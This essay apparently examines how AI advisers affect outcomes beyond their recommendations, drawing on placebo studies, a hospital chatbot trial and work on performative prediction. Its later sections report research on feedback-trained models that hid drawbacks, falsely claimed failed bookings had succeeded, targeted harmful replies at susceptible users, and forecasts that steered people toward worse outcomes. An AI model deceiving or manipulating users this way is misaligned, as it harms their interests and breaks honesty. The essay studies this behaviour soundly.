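An invitation might raise scores simply because people who expect help approach the task with more confidence. Several experiments have tested this by telling people they had AI support when they had none.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two such experiments with word puzzles. In the first, they told some participants that an AI would adjust the difficulty to their stress level, read through their webcam, and told others that the difficulty would respond to their errors. A control group expected no adjustment. None of the puzzles actually adapted. Among the 255 people in the analysis, the three groups solved 67.6%, 71.1% and 70.6% of the puzzles, and neither supposed AI made a significant difference.

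In the second experiment, 75 people did the task both with and without the supposed webcam system. They expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles (61%) with it and 21.1 (53%) without it, but solved 61.2% and 60.8%. People who expected more from the AI improved more when they thought they had it (a correlation of 0.28), which Kosch and colleagues take as partial support for an effect on performance. The randomised comparison is better evidence, because the description raised expectations by more than three puzzles on average. If expectations improved performance much, the average score should have risen too.

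A later experiment did find a tiny effect. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen. For half of the session, participants believed an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress level, supposedly measured by electrodes on their fingers. With the sham AI, they responded in 604 milliseconds on average and got 90.07% of the letters right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.35% without it. Practice had a larger effect on speed, as responses were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session.

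Participants who had read that the system made performance worse and increased stress still expected, on the whole, to do better with it. An online follow-up, which analysed 90 people and measured only expectations, again found optimism about overall performance and speed after a negative description. This suggests that an experimenter can't remove expectations just by writing a discouraging invitation. The speed advantage didn't depend on whether participants said afterwards that they had believed in the AI, which fits a placebo explanation less well. Only 27 of the 64 had fully believed in it.

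More recent work has mostly found changed expectations without changed performance. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. In two of the three rounds, the students believed AI was improving the cursor's movements. Their expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but a combined measure of speed and accuracy barely changed (5.54 bits per second without the supposed AI, and 5.57 and 5.60 with it). Error rates and perceived workload didn't differ significantly either. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could easily have missed one as small as Kloft and colleagues found.

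These tasks take minutes, while a student revises for weeks. The closest evidence on longer periods comes from outside AI. *Effects of an open-label placebo on divergent thinking performance* cites an earlier study in which 21 days of a placebo failed to improve students' midterm results. The paper's own placebo improved mood and expectations but not creative performance. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* found that participants' beliefs about whether an AI or a human had written their feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms. All the participants were getting real feedback, though, so the trial tests the effect of the label "AI" and not the effect of believing that one has help.

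So the expectation of help probably has little effect on exam scores. It is more worrying when the outcome is a survey answer, such as how much students think they learned. In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, people still rated their performance higher with the imaginary AI after finishing the puzzles. Expectations could also matter for financial advice. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* describes research in which people with high expectations of a sham technology made riskier decisions, so an invitation could raise or lower savers' returns before the adviser recommends anything.

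### Relaxing, and being left out

Having help available could also make people try less. A student with an invitation might skip a difficult chapter, planning to ask the adviser about it later, and then never get round to it. That student is a never-taker with a negative direct effect. (Effort can also fall during a conversation, but that requires use.)

There isn't much evidence that availability alone does this. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had asked an AI for direct solutions were less likely to persist with later tasks than people who hadn't used AI. The loss was concentrated in the first group, not among people who had AI available but didn't use it. Participants selected themselves into these groups, so the comparison isn't randomised, but the groups had similar solve and skip rates on a test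 beforehand.

Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, found that merely labelling work as AI-written can reduce people's effort. They showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands the same three slogans for a public health campaign, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a human professional had. About 26% of participants then offered a slogan of their own, and the AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, mainly in the Dutch sample. However, none of the participants had an AI to help them, and Nikolova and colleagues note that an AI label increased effort in an earlier experiment that measured it differently. The direction of this channel is therefore uncertain.

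The last channel is the invitation's effect on people who don't receive one. If they learn that others are getting an AI adviser, they may become discouraged or work harder to compensate. They are also likely to overestimate what they are missing. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people doing simple tasks predicted that AI would reduce their effort by 0.90 points on a workload scale, but the actual reduction was 0.62. They predicted the effort with AI accurately but overestimated the effort of working alone.

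How much the control group's disappointment matters depends on what its members know. In Gallegos's first experiment, a third of the control group hadn't heard of the assistant by the midterm, and the rest were free to use it, so they had little to be disappointed about. Contractor and Reyes's control group had more reason to be disappointed. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. A supervisor told one group that AI was allowed and the other that it was forbidden, at a college where more than 80% of students already used it. The group allowed to use AI reported 11% more enjoyment, and the control group overestimated how much AI would have raised their scores. Some of the difference in enjoyment could therefore come from the control group's annoyance at losing a familiar tool, although the experiment can't separate this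 from the pleasure of using it.

Permission to use AI also made students more likely to break the rules of a test after the study period, which barred both groups from using AI or other resources. The increase was 5.6 percentage points according to supervisors and 9.6 according to students. Permission could therefore raise the score of a never-taker who ignored ChatGPT while studying but looked something up during the test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that rule-breaking may account for 17% to 22% of the 7.2-point ITT effect on the percentage of correct answers. Removing that share would lower their estimate per user from 10.4 points to between 8.1 and 8.6. Nobody broke the rules on a second test a week later, when the ITT effect was 3.9 points.

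## Effects of the conversation apart from the recommendation

Two students who both keep to the recommended timetable can score differently if only one of them has talked to the adviser. The conversation may have drawn that student's attention to new topics, changed how they feel about ignoring advice, lifted their mood or made them work less hard. Two students who both ignore the timetable can differ in the same ways. Any such difference can bias the estimated effect of following the timetable.

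### A chatbot for hospital patients

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Patients booked appointments online, about a day ahead on average. Randomly chosen patients received a link to a medical chatbot straight after booking, and the hospital sent them a separate message encouraging them to use it before the visit.

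The experiment randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group, then randomly gave chatbot access to half of the appointments with exposed doctors. No patient of an unexposed doctor had access. Comparing patients of the same exposed doctor with and without access gives the effect of the offer. Comparing the exposed doctors' patients without access with the unexposed doctors' patients tests for spillovers, which would occur if doctors who kept meeting chatbot users began to treat everyone differently. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in the second comparison, so the patients without access seem to be a fair control group.

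The main analysis covers 11,666 completed visits to exposed doctors. Of the 5,828 visits with access to the chatbot, 998 (17.1%) were preceded by the patient using it.

| Outcome of the visit | Average | ITT effect, in percentage points | Estimated effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 (0.6) | −26.7 (3.7) |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine | 18% | −2.2 (0.7) | −12.9 (4.2) |
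| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 (0.6) | −8.9 (3.7) |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 (0.8) | +16.1 (4.6) |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 (0.7) | −7.0 (4.0) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Some patients came more than once and could have access to the chatbot at one visit but not another, so a few people in the control group may already have read its advice. Among first visits alone, the offer reduced prescribing by 3.7 points and raised testing by 3.6, which does not change the overall findings.

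The drop of 27 points is a valid estimate of the effect of using the chatbot if the link and the message had no effect except through its use. The estimate applies to patients who use the chatbot when offered it, who were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. The assumption seems reasonable, since the message encouraged patients to use a tool and most of them probably had little experience with AI. Still, 27 points is a large effect when 81.5% of conversations were a single question and answer, and dividing by 17% would magnify even a slight effect of the message on patients who never opened the chatbot.

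The estimate is not the effect of following any particular piece of advice. To see why, suppose a researcher takes the advice to be "avoid unnecessary medicine", counts a visit without a prescription as following it, and asks whether following it keeps patients from coming back. The Wald ratio is 1.2 / 4.6, a fall of 26 points in return visits for each prescription avoided. A researcher who takes the advice to be "get tested" would calculate 1.2 / 2.7, a fall of 44 points for each additional visit with a test. Both figures are hard to believe when only 16% of visits lead to a return within two weeks, and they can't both be right, because each calculation credits a single piece of advice with everything the chatbot did. (Chen and colleagues make neither calculation. They also warn that fewer return visits needn't mean better health.)

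In a footnote, Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors facing better-informed and less deferential patients may order extra tests to protect themselves in case of a dispute. A patient who ignores the chatbot's advice to ask about tests could therefore get one anyway by mentioning the chatbot. Among surveyed patients who had used the chatbot, 80.6% said they had told their doctor.

The experiment can't show whether doctors ordered more tests to protect themselves from lawsuits or because patients asked for them. Chen and colleagues lean towards patients' requests, because testing rose mainly among doctors who welcomed patients' input. Among doctors who called patients' outside medical knowledge "very helpful", access raised testing by about 9 points and cut prescribing by about 10 points. Among the others, testing changed by less than 1 point and prescribing by 3.5 points. This is decent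 evidence, but the researchers asked about these attitudes only after the experiment, and a doctor can welcome patients' input and still worry about lawsuits.

### Agenda-setting

An adviser sets the agenda when it raises topics the person hadn't asked about. Chen and colleagues could measure this because the chatbot's logs contained 1,192 exchanges, each with a patient's message and the chatbot's reply.

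| Topic | Share of patients' messages | Share of chatbot's replies | Share of those replies with a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 3.3% |
| General medication | 11.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 87.6% |

Hardly anyone asked about antibiotics, but nearly a fifth of the replies mentioned them, usually with a warning. Some told patients not to take antibiotics on their own initiative. A patient who is about to see a doctor and has no antibiotics at home is already following that advice, so D is 1 with or without the chatbot. But the warning may lead the patient to ask whether an antibiotic is necessary, and the doctor may then decide not to prescribe one, which changes the outcome without changing D.

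The table probably overstates how far the chatbot changed the subject. Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong, and a useful answer will often mention tests or treatments. The replies also tended to be longer than the messages, so they were more likely to contain one of the keywords that Chen and colleagues searched for.

It's also hard to distinguish agenda-setting from recommending in the logs. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the replies, and instructed it to count a list of tests with their diagnostic purposes as a recommendation to have them. By that standard, 94.5% of the replies that mentioned tests recommended them without any caution. Some of these replies may have done little more than tell patients the tests existed.

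Other chatbots would probably have similar effects. Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, and medication without caution in 10% to 56% of mentions. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of liability.

Patients may also remember topics from the conversation. The chatbot link expired after the visit, but three to six months later, visits by patients given access were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. The difference in prescribing had disappeared. The testing result is only marginally significant, and some patients may have switched to other AI tools.

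Financial advice is a simpler example. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked Americans to write requests for advice on spending and investing, and sent the requests to GPT-5.2. Keeping money readily available was mentioned by 6% of respondents but in 84% of replies, mostly because the model often recommended an emergency fund. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 3.5% of requests and 59% of replies.

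Suppose someone asks how much to invest in shares and ignores the answer, but notices a remark about savings accounts and moves $20,000 of idle cash to an account that pays 4 percentage points more interest. That person gains $800 a year without following the advice on shares. Calling the remark about savings accounts a second recommendation instead of agenda-setting wouldn't help a researcher whose D records only the first. We don't know how often people would act like the person in this example, because Choukhmane and colleagues simulated the results of following the advice rather than observing people act on it.

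### Framing

A recommendation also changes what the alternatives mean. A student who revises in their own way after receiving one is going against advice, and may feel worse about a bad result than if they had received none.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as a choice between a safe and a risky action. Playing safe when the risk would have paid off costs $c_I$, and taking the risk when it goes wrong costs $c_{II}$. If an algorithm recommended the safe action, taking the risk and being wrong costs the decision-maker an additional amount Δ. When p is the probability that the risk goes wrong, the expected costs of the risky and safe actions are $p(c_{II} + \Delta)$ and $(1-p)c_I$, so the person takes the risk only if

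$$p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}.$$

With $c_I = 1$ and $c_{II} = 3$, the threshold is 25% if Δ is zero and 20% if Δ is 1. Suppose someone puts the probability at 22% after taking the recommendation into account as information. They would take the risk if going against the advice carried no extra penalty, but with Δ = 1 they choose the safe option.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why Δ might be positive. Overruling an algorithm may lead to an audit or a backlash, as when a judge releases a defendant against its recommendation and the defendant commits another crime. The recommendation may also become the reference point for judging results, and people tend to feel losses from a reference point more strongly than gains. In the model, people then follow recommendations too often and make too little use of their own knowledge. In some settings, this makes any recommendation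 worse than none.

So far, the extra loss from going against advice only changes what people do, which the exclusion restriction allows. Whether framing also violates the restriction depends on which outcome researchers measure. In the model, the designer of the algorithm loses $c_{II}$ when a risk goes wrong, whatever the algorithm recommended, but the person who took the risk loses $c_{II} + \Delta$ if they did so against advice. Regret doesn't directly change exam marks or bank balances, so they resemble the designer's loss, while satisfaction and well-being resemble the person's. On those last two measures, an invitation can make never-takers worse off by giving them advice that they regret ignoring.

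The evidence that AI advice has this effect is indirect. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new consultant who gets help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst and then writes a report that disappoints the client. Participants reported more regret when they had gone against what their colleagues or boss usually did. Using the AI also increased regret, but less so where using AI was normal. However, the experiment concerns norms about where to get help rather than recommendations to do something specific, and participants only imagined the bad result.

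*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that concern about their image made people follow an AI's recommendations less often. Social pressure might therefore also make Δ negative for someone who would be embarrassed to be seen obeying a chatbot.

In the hospital, the chatbot may have changed how patients regarded their doctors' advice. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with access to the chatbot said they intended to comply fully with the doctor's recommendations, compared with about 90% of those without. With controls, the difference is 4.1 percentage points (standard error 1.9). Two patients with the same prescription might therefore take different amounts of the medicine. The hospital's records show no difference in whether patients bought their medicine or completed their tests, but people don't always take what they buy. Only 13% of patients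 answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among those with access, so the result may partly reflect who chose to respond.

### Mood

A conversation can also change how people feel before they follow any advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The advice groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the control group discussed their hobbies. Immediately afterwards, well-being was lower in the advice groups than in the control group, by 0.09 on a score that combined several questionnaires (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Participants had not yet had time to act on the advice, so the conversation itself must have caused the difference. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04).

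Later, 75.6% of the advice groups and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed the chatbot's advice. If a researcher used the assigned topic as an instrument for following advice and the first set of well-being scores as the outcome, the Wald ratio would be −0.09 / 0.161 = −0.56. This would mean that following the advice lowered well-being scores recorded before people had followed it.

Using the later scores removes this absurdity but not the underlying problem. Following advice might mean joining a running club in one group and changing jobs in the other, so D doesn't measure the same action in both groups. D is also self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who tend to say they followed advice may also tend to say they feel better.

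The trial also randomised whether the chatbot had personal information about the participant, such as their questionnaire answers. Personalisation raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08). If the whole gain came from the extra people who followed the advice, each of them would have gained about 0.05 / 0.041 = 1.2. But well-being improved by only 0.11 more among followers than among non-followers, so personalisation probably helped in some other way. Participants may have felt better understood. The chatbot may also have given better advice, in which case people who would have followed it anyway benefited too.

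Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied personalisation over a longer period. In their trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the participant's answers to an intake survey, and the third's had no personal information. The reported outcomes include closeness to the chatbot and regret, but no general measure of well-being. Closeness grew over the five days in all three groups, and personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness or regret.

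More worryingly, participants in the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice at the end than at the start. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Someone who stops consulting friends may have a different outcome whether or not they follow the chatbot's recommendations. However, every participant talked to a chatbot, so Akbulut and colleagues can't rule out that comfort would have declined without one.

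The hospital trial gives weaker evidence on mood. Among patients with access to the chatbot, 83.3% were very satisfied with their visit, compared with about 86% of the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If it's real, the chatbot made patients less happy with their doctors, even though 84% of the surveyed users rated the chatbot itself very helpful.

Brief recommendations may affect people less than conversations do. In the moral-decision experiment in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants' positive feelings declined during the task by similar amounts whether they received recommendations from an AI, from humans or from neither. The groups also found the task about equally demanding.

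### Effort

Other experiments have found that advice changes how long people spend on a decision. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then chose again. When the AI agreed with their first choice, they took 54% as long over the second as when it disagreed.

People whose first choice matches the AI's suggestion picked the recommended action without help, so they are always-takers for that decision unless they change their minds. If the AI's agreement leads them not to recheck their choice, they will miss mistakes they share with the AI. The 54% doesn't show that this happened, because the AI may agree with people more often on easy questions, and the comparison is with cases where the AI disagreed, not cases without an AI.

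How the AI presents a suggestion also affects how long people take. Participants took 1.9 times as long when the AI highlighted the features behind its suggestion as when it gave no explanation, and 4.0 times as long when it explained them in text. They presumably spent some of that extra time reading.

Professionals also work faster with AI recommendations. *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) studied technologists who classify short segments of overnight recordings into stages of sleep. AI recommendations cut the time technologists spent on each segment of a conventional recording by about 13%, but the technologists spent longer on a segment when the recommendation was wrong.

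Researchers can't fix this exclusion-restriction failure by adjusting for time spent. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who took longer after seeing an AI's recommendation were more likely to revise their beliefs, and made larger revisions. The paper warns against a causal reading, because deciding to revise and moving the slider both take time. Time after the recommendation is therefore partly a result of the decision, and controlling for it can introduce new bias.

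Time is also a poor guide to what people did with the advice. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) raises the possibility that some participants used AI only out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. Someone who checks a correct answer counts as following the advice, though the AI may have changed only their confidence.

The conversation can change how carefully people answer in ways that response time doesn't measure. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who receive AI advice are less willing to admit that they don't know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate. If some of them reject the AI's answer but guess instead of leaving a blank, a test that penalises wrong answers will take marks off for their wrong guesses, even though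 they didn't follow the advice.

These changes matter only if effort affects the outcome. The experiment on image concerns deliberately used a task in which effort makes little difference. The average response took 14 seconds, and spending an extra 10 seconds on a question was associated with accuracy 2.2 percentage points lower. That choice protects the experiment from effects that run through effort, but it makes the task unlike revising for an exam, where extra work usually helps. Short laboratory tasks may therefore understate how much an adviser can change outcomes through effort.

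The hospital chatbot asked patients to describe their symptoms in detail, which could help prepare them for consultations that lasted only about nine minutes. Of the exposed doctors, 24.8% said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of the unexposed doctors. A clearer description could change the diagnosis and the prescription even if the patient ignored the chatbot's recommendations. However, the difference between the two groups of doctors is imprecisely estimated, and it seems too large for the chatbot alone to explain, since fewer than one in ten of the exposed doctors' patients had used it.

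## Why advisers rewarded on outcomes use these other channels

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which the system produces many messages, the developer scores what follows, and training makes high-scoring messages more common. If an AI adviser's score depends on what happens to users, training favours any wording that raises the score, including wording that doesn't change whether users follow the recommendation. By contrast, when an invitation email includes a study tip, nobody chose the tip for its effect on the researcher's estimate.

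### Three ways to earn the same reward

Suppose the study adviser now sends each student a forecast, pass or fail, along with the timetable. Both are part of r, and s is still everything else in the conversation. The adviser earns a reward of 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't. For a given student, the chance of a match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_{d=0,1} P(D=d \mid r,s) \times P(Y \text{ matches } r \mid D=d,\, r,\, s).$$

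The first factor is the chance that the student makes decision d, and the second is the chance that the forecast then comes true. Training can raise the total in three ways. The adviser can get better at forecasting what was going to happen anyway. It can steer students towards the decision that makes its forecast more likely to come true. Or it can change the outcome given the decision, for example by explaining the course material to a student it predicts will pass.

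| | Keep to the timetable | Pass if they keep to it | Pass if they don't | Forecast | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 60% | "Pass" for everyone | 70% |
| Know more | 50% | 80% | 60% | "Fail" for the weakest tenth | 74% |
| Change the decision | 70% | 80% | 60% | "Pass" for everyone | 74% |
| Change the outcome | 50% | 84% | 64% | "Pass" for everyone | 74% |

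In the second row, the adviser has identified the tenth of students who have only a 30% chance of passing. Forecasting "fail" for them is right 70% of the time, compared with 30% for "pass", which adds 0.1 × 40 = 4 percentage points to overall accuracy (assuming the students don't react to the forecast).

Only the bottom row breaks the exclusion restriction for following, because there the conversation raises the pass rate whatever the student decides.

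The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.74 in all three cases, so the developer can't tell from the reward which one has happened. The training algorithm doesn't distinguish them either. A standard method, the policy gradient, adjusts the system in the direction

$$\nabla J = E[\,R \, \nabla \log \pi(r,s)\,],$$

where J is the average reward, R is the reward for one conversation and π(r,s) is the probability that the adviser sends those messages. R is the only term that depends on what happened to the student, and it is 1 for a match however the match came about.

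Training an adviser on outcomes selects for direct effects, which an ordinary encouragement design does not do. The letter in the flu trial may have directly affected patients' health, but that would have been an accident, because nobody picked its wording from thousands of candidates by checking whose patients stayed healthy. Training on outcomes does something close to that. Direct effects will therefore tend to grow as training continues, and a researcher who finds none in one version of an adviser can't assume the next version has none.

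Changing the decision can also break the restriction if D records the decision too crudely. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that aims to bring someone's final decision to a target, knowing that the person will average its recommendation with their own view. For example, if a student plans to revise for 6 hours a week and gives both views equal weight, an adviser with a target of 10 hours will recommend 14. If D is 1 only for students who do the full 14 hours, this student counts as not following the advice, even though it added four hours a week.

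### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts that influence the thing they are forecasting. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer will default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They define a model's performative risk as its average error on the data that result from using it:

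$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Z for a person's features and outcome, and ℓ for the error. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the distribution of the data, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, conclude that a model can predict well by learning existing patterns or by steering people towards patterns that are easier to predict. Steering includes both changing people's decisions and changing their outcomes given those decisions, and a test of the exclusion restriction would need to separate these two effects.

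Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin. In exam terms, let X be 1 for students who attend lectures and −1 for students who don't. The model forecasts a chance of passing of 0.5 + θX, and the real chance is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where μ reflects attendance and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. If the model's error is the squared difference between forecast and result, a model that ignores its own influence uses θ = μ. A model whose forecasts are correct given their influence uses θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the smallest possible error comes from θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, this gives:

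| Model | θ | Forecast for attenders | Attenders' real chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.100 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| Correct given its influence | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Smallest error | 0.200 | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The model with the smallest error makes exaggerated forecasts. Its 70% forecast for attenders is too high, but the forecast pushes their real chance of passing further from 50%, where results are hardest to predict. For the same reason, the model lowers non-attenders' chance of passing to 35%, from the 40% they would have had without any influence. More broadly, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that scoring rules designed to reward honest forecasts generally stop doing so once the forecasts affect the outcome.

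The coin example doesn't specify how a forecast changes the result. A student who expects to fail might abandon the timetable, which the exclusion restriction allows. The student might also keep to the timetable but panic in the exam, which violates the restriction.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example in which the adviser affects the outcome only through a person's decision. The person wants to succeed and must choose between an action with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If it forecasts both actions honestly, the person takes the better one and the adviser's average score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the better action a 20% chance but forecasts the other honestly, the person takes the worse action and the average score rises to −0.56. Rewarding accuracy therefore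 favours persuading people to take the worse but more predictable action.

Hudson's solution is to make two or more advisers compete on accuracy in a zero-sum contest, so that none gains by steering the choice. But the proof assumes that each action's chance of success is fixed. Advice that changed how well someone carried out an action would violate this assumption, which amounts to the exclusion restriction.

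Measuring how much a forecast changes outcomes is difficult even without separating the channels. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, want to know

$$E[\,Y \mid X=x,\ do(\hat{Y}=\hat{y})\,],$$

the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their forecast to ŷ. Usually the forecast is a fixed function of the features, so everyone with the same features gets the same forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that data from such a system can't, in general, separate the forecast's effect from the effect of the features. Researchers need a record of the forecasts and at least one of three further things:

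- The forecasts vary randomly between people with the same features.
- The forecasting model is more complex than the real relationship between features and outcomes, so the two effects have different shapes.
- The forecasts fall into categories, so nearly identical people on either side of a cut-off get different ones.

The second and third also require the effects of the features and the forecast to add without interacting. Random variation therefore looks like the safest basis for a study of AI advice.

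Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the model affects outcomes only through the recorded forecast. A chatbot's forecast comes with a whole conversation, so researchers would have to treat the conversation as part of the forecast. They would then have the total effect of the messages, without separating out the effect through the decision. The paper also discusses forecasts that affect outcomes only through a later decision, where randomness in the decision is enough, but that case already assumes the exclusion restriction.

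### Matching, good outcomes and approval

An adviser rewarded for matches gets the same reward for correctly forecasting failure as for correctly forecasting success. As the non-attenders in the coin example show, forecasts can become more accurate by making things worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) raises the same concern. Requiring forecasts to stay correct after they have influenced outcomes doesn't solve this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that developers can always find such forecasts efficiently, but warns that they aren't always desirable.

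A developer could instead reward good outcomes, such as a high exam score. The adviser then gains nothing from a student's failure, which is better for students. But this reward doesn't help the researcher, because the adviser now benefits from giving useful explanations, whatever it forecast.

Many developers reward an adviser for approval, such as a thumbs-up, which users usually give before they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) argues that this gives a chatbot an incentive to manipulate users' expectations, and proposes simulating the consequences of a decision before asking for a rating. Approval can rise without any change in the outcome, so training on it may do little to bias an estimate of the effect on exam scores. The bias is a serious problem if the outcome is a satisfaction survey, because the adviser was trained on nearly the same thing the researcher measures.

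### Rewarding only the permitted paths

Developers can also change which effects count towards the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that it's hard to specify what state they should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating them. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective rewards an agent only for effects that don't run through the delicate part.

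In one simple example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An agent trained on the ordinary reward pushes them. Under a path-specific objective, training calculates the reward for the short way as if the person were still blocking it, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way.

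For the study adviser, the permitted path is the student's decision. An ordinary reward for good outcomes depends on Y(D(r,s), s), the score after the conversation and whatever decision it led to. A path-specific reward would depend on

$$Y(D(r,s),\, 0),$$

the score the student would get after making that same decision but without the conversation's other effects. The adviser would gain by persuading students to keep to a good timetable, and gain nothing by explaining the course material. If the exclusion restriction holds, Y(d,s) = Y(d,0) and the two rewards are identical. The path-specific objective is therefore the developer's counterpart of exclusion: the researcher assumes that the other paths have no effect, and the developer arranges for them to earn no reward.

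The developer has the same difficulty as the researcher, because nobody observes the score a student would have got by making the same decision without the conversation. Farquhar and colleagues say that experiments can't identify path-specific effects over more than one time step, so they calculate them in simulations. For a single step, experiments can be enough, but only in models without hidden common causes, such as how well organised a student is.

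Removing the reward for an effect also does not remove the effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation where systems recommended articles to ten types of user, whose tastes drifted towards whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. An adviser trained this way could still explain a topic well enough to raise scores, though this direct effect would again be accidental.

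A simpler option is to reward the adviser on outcomes it can't influence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) contrasts ordinary supervised learning, where the correct answers don't depend on the system's output, with a stock-price forecaster that is scored against prices set after people have traded on its forecasts. Only the forecaster has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Developers can get closer to ordinary supervised learning by scoring an adviser only on cases where nobody saw its advice.

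### What training experiments have found

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and their later ratings depended partly on how it went. The trained model left out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The training thus changed users' decisions, but the simulation deliberately made the harmful choice feel good, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

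In another setting, a booking failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that it had succeeded. This raised its ratings but didn't change the outcome, since the user had no ticket either way. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but started discouraging users from making them. In one version of a therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, and the model learned to send such replies to those users and behave normally with everyone else. A researcher who reads a sample of conversations could easily miss this behaviour.

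El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. The trained models won only 50.1% to 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions. In one model's social media posts, the rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but in the other's it fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost the same share as in the simulation. Nobody bought anything, so we don't know whether buyers would have been happy with the products.

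The best evidence from real users comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a larger Llama model partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a reply with a heart. They then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to different versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
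|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

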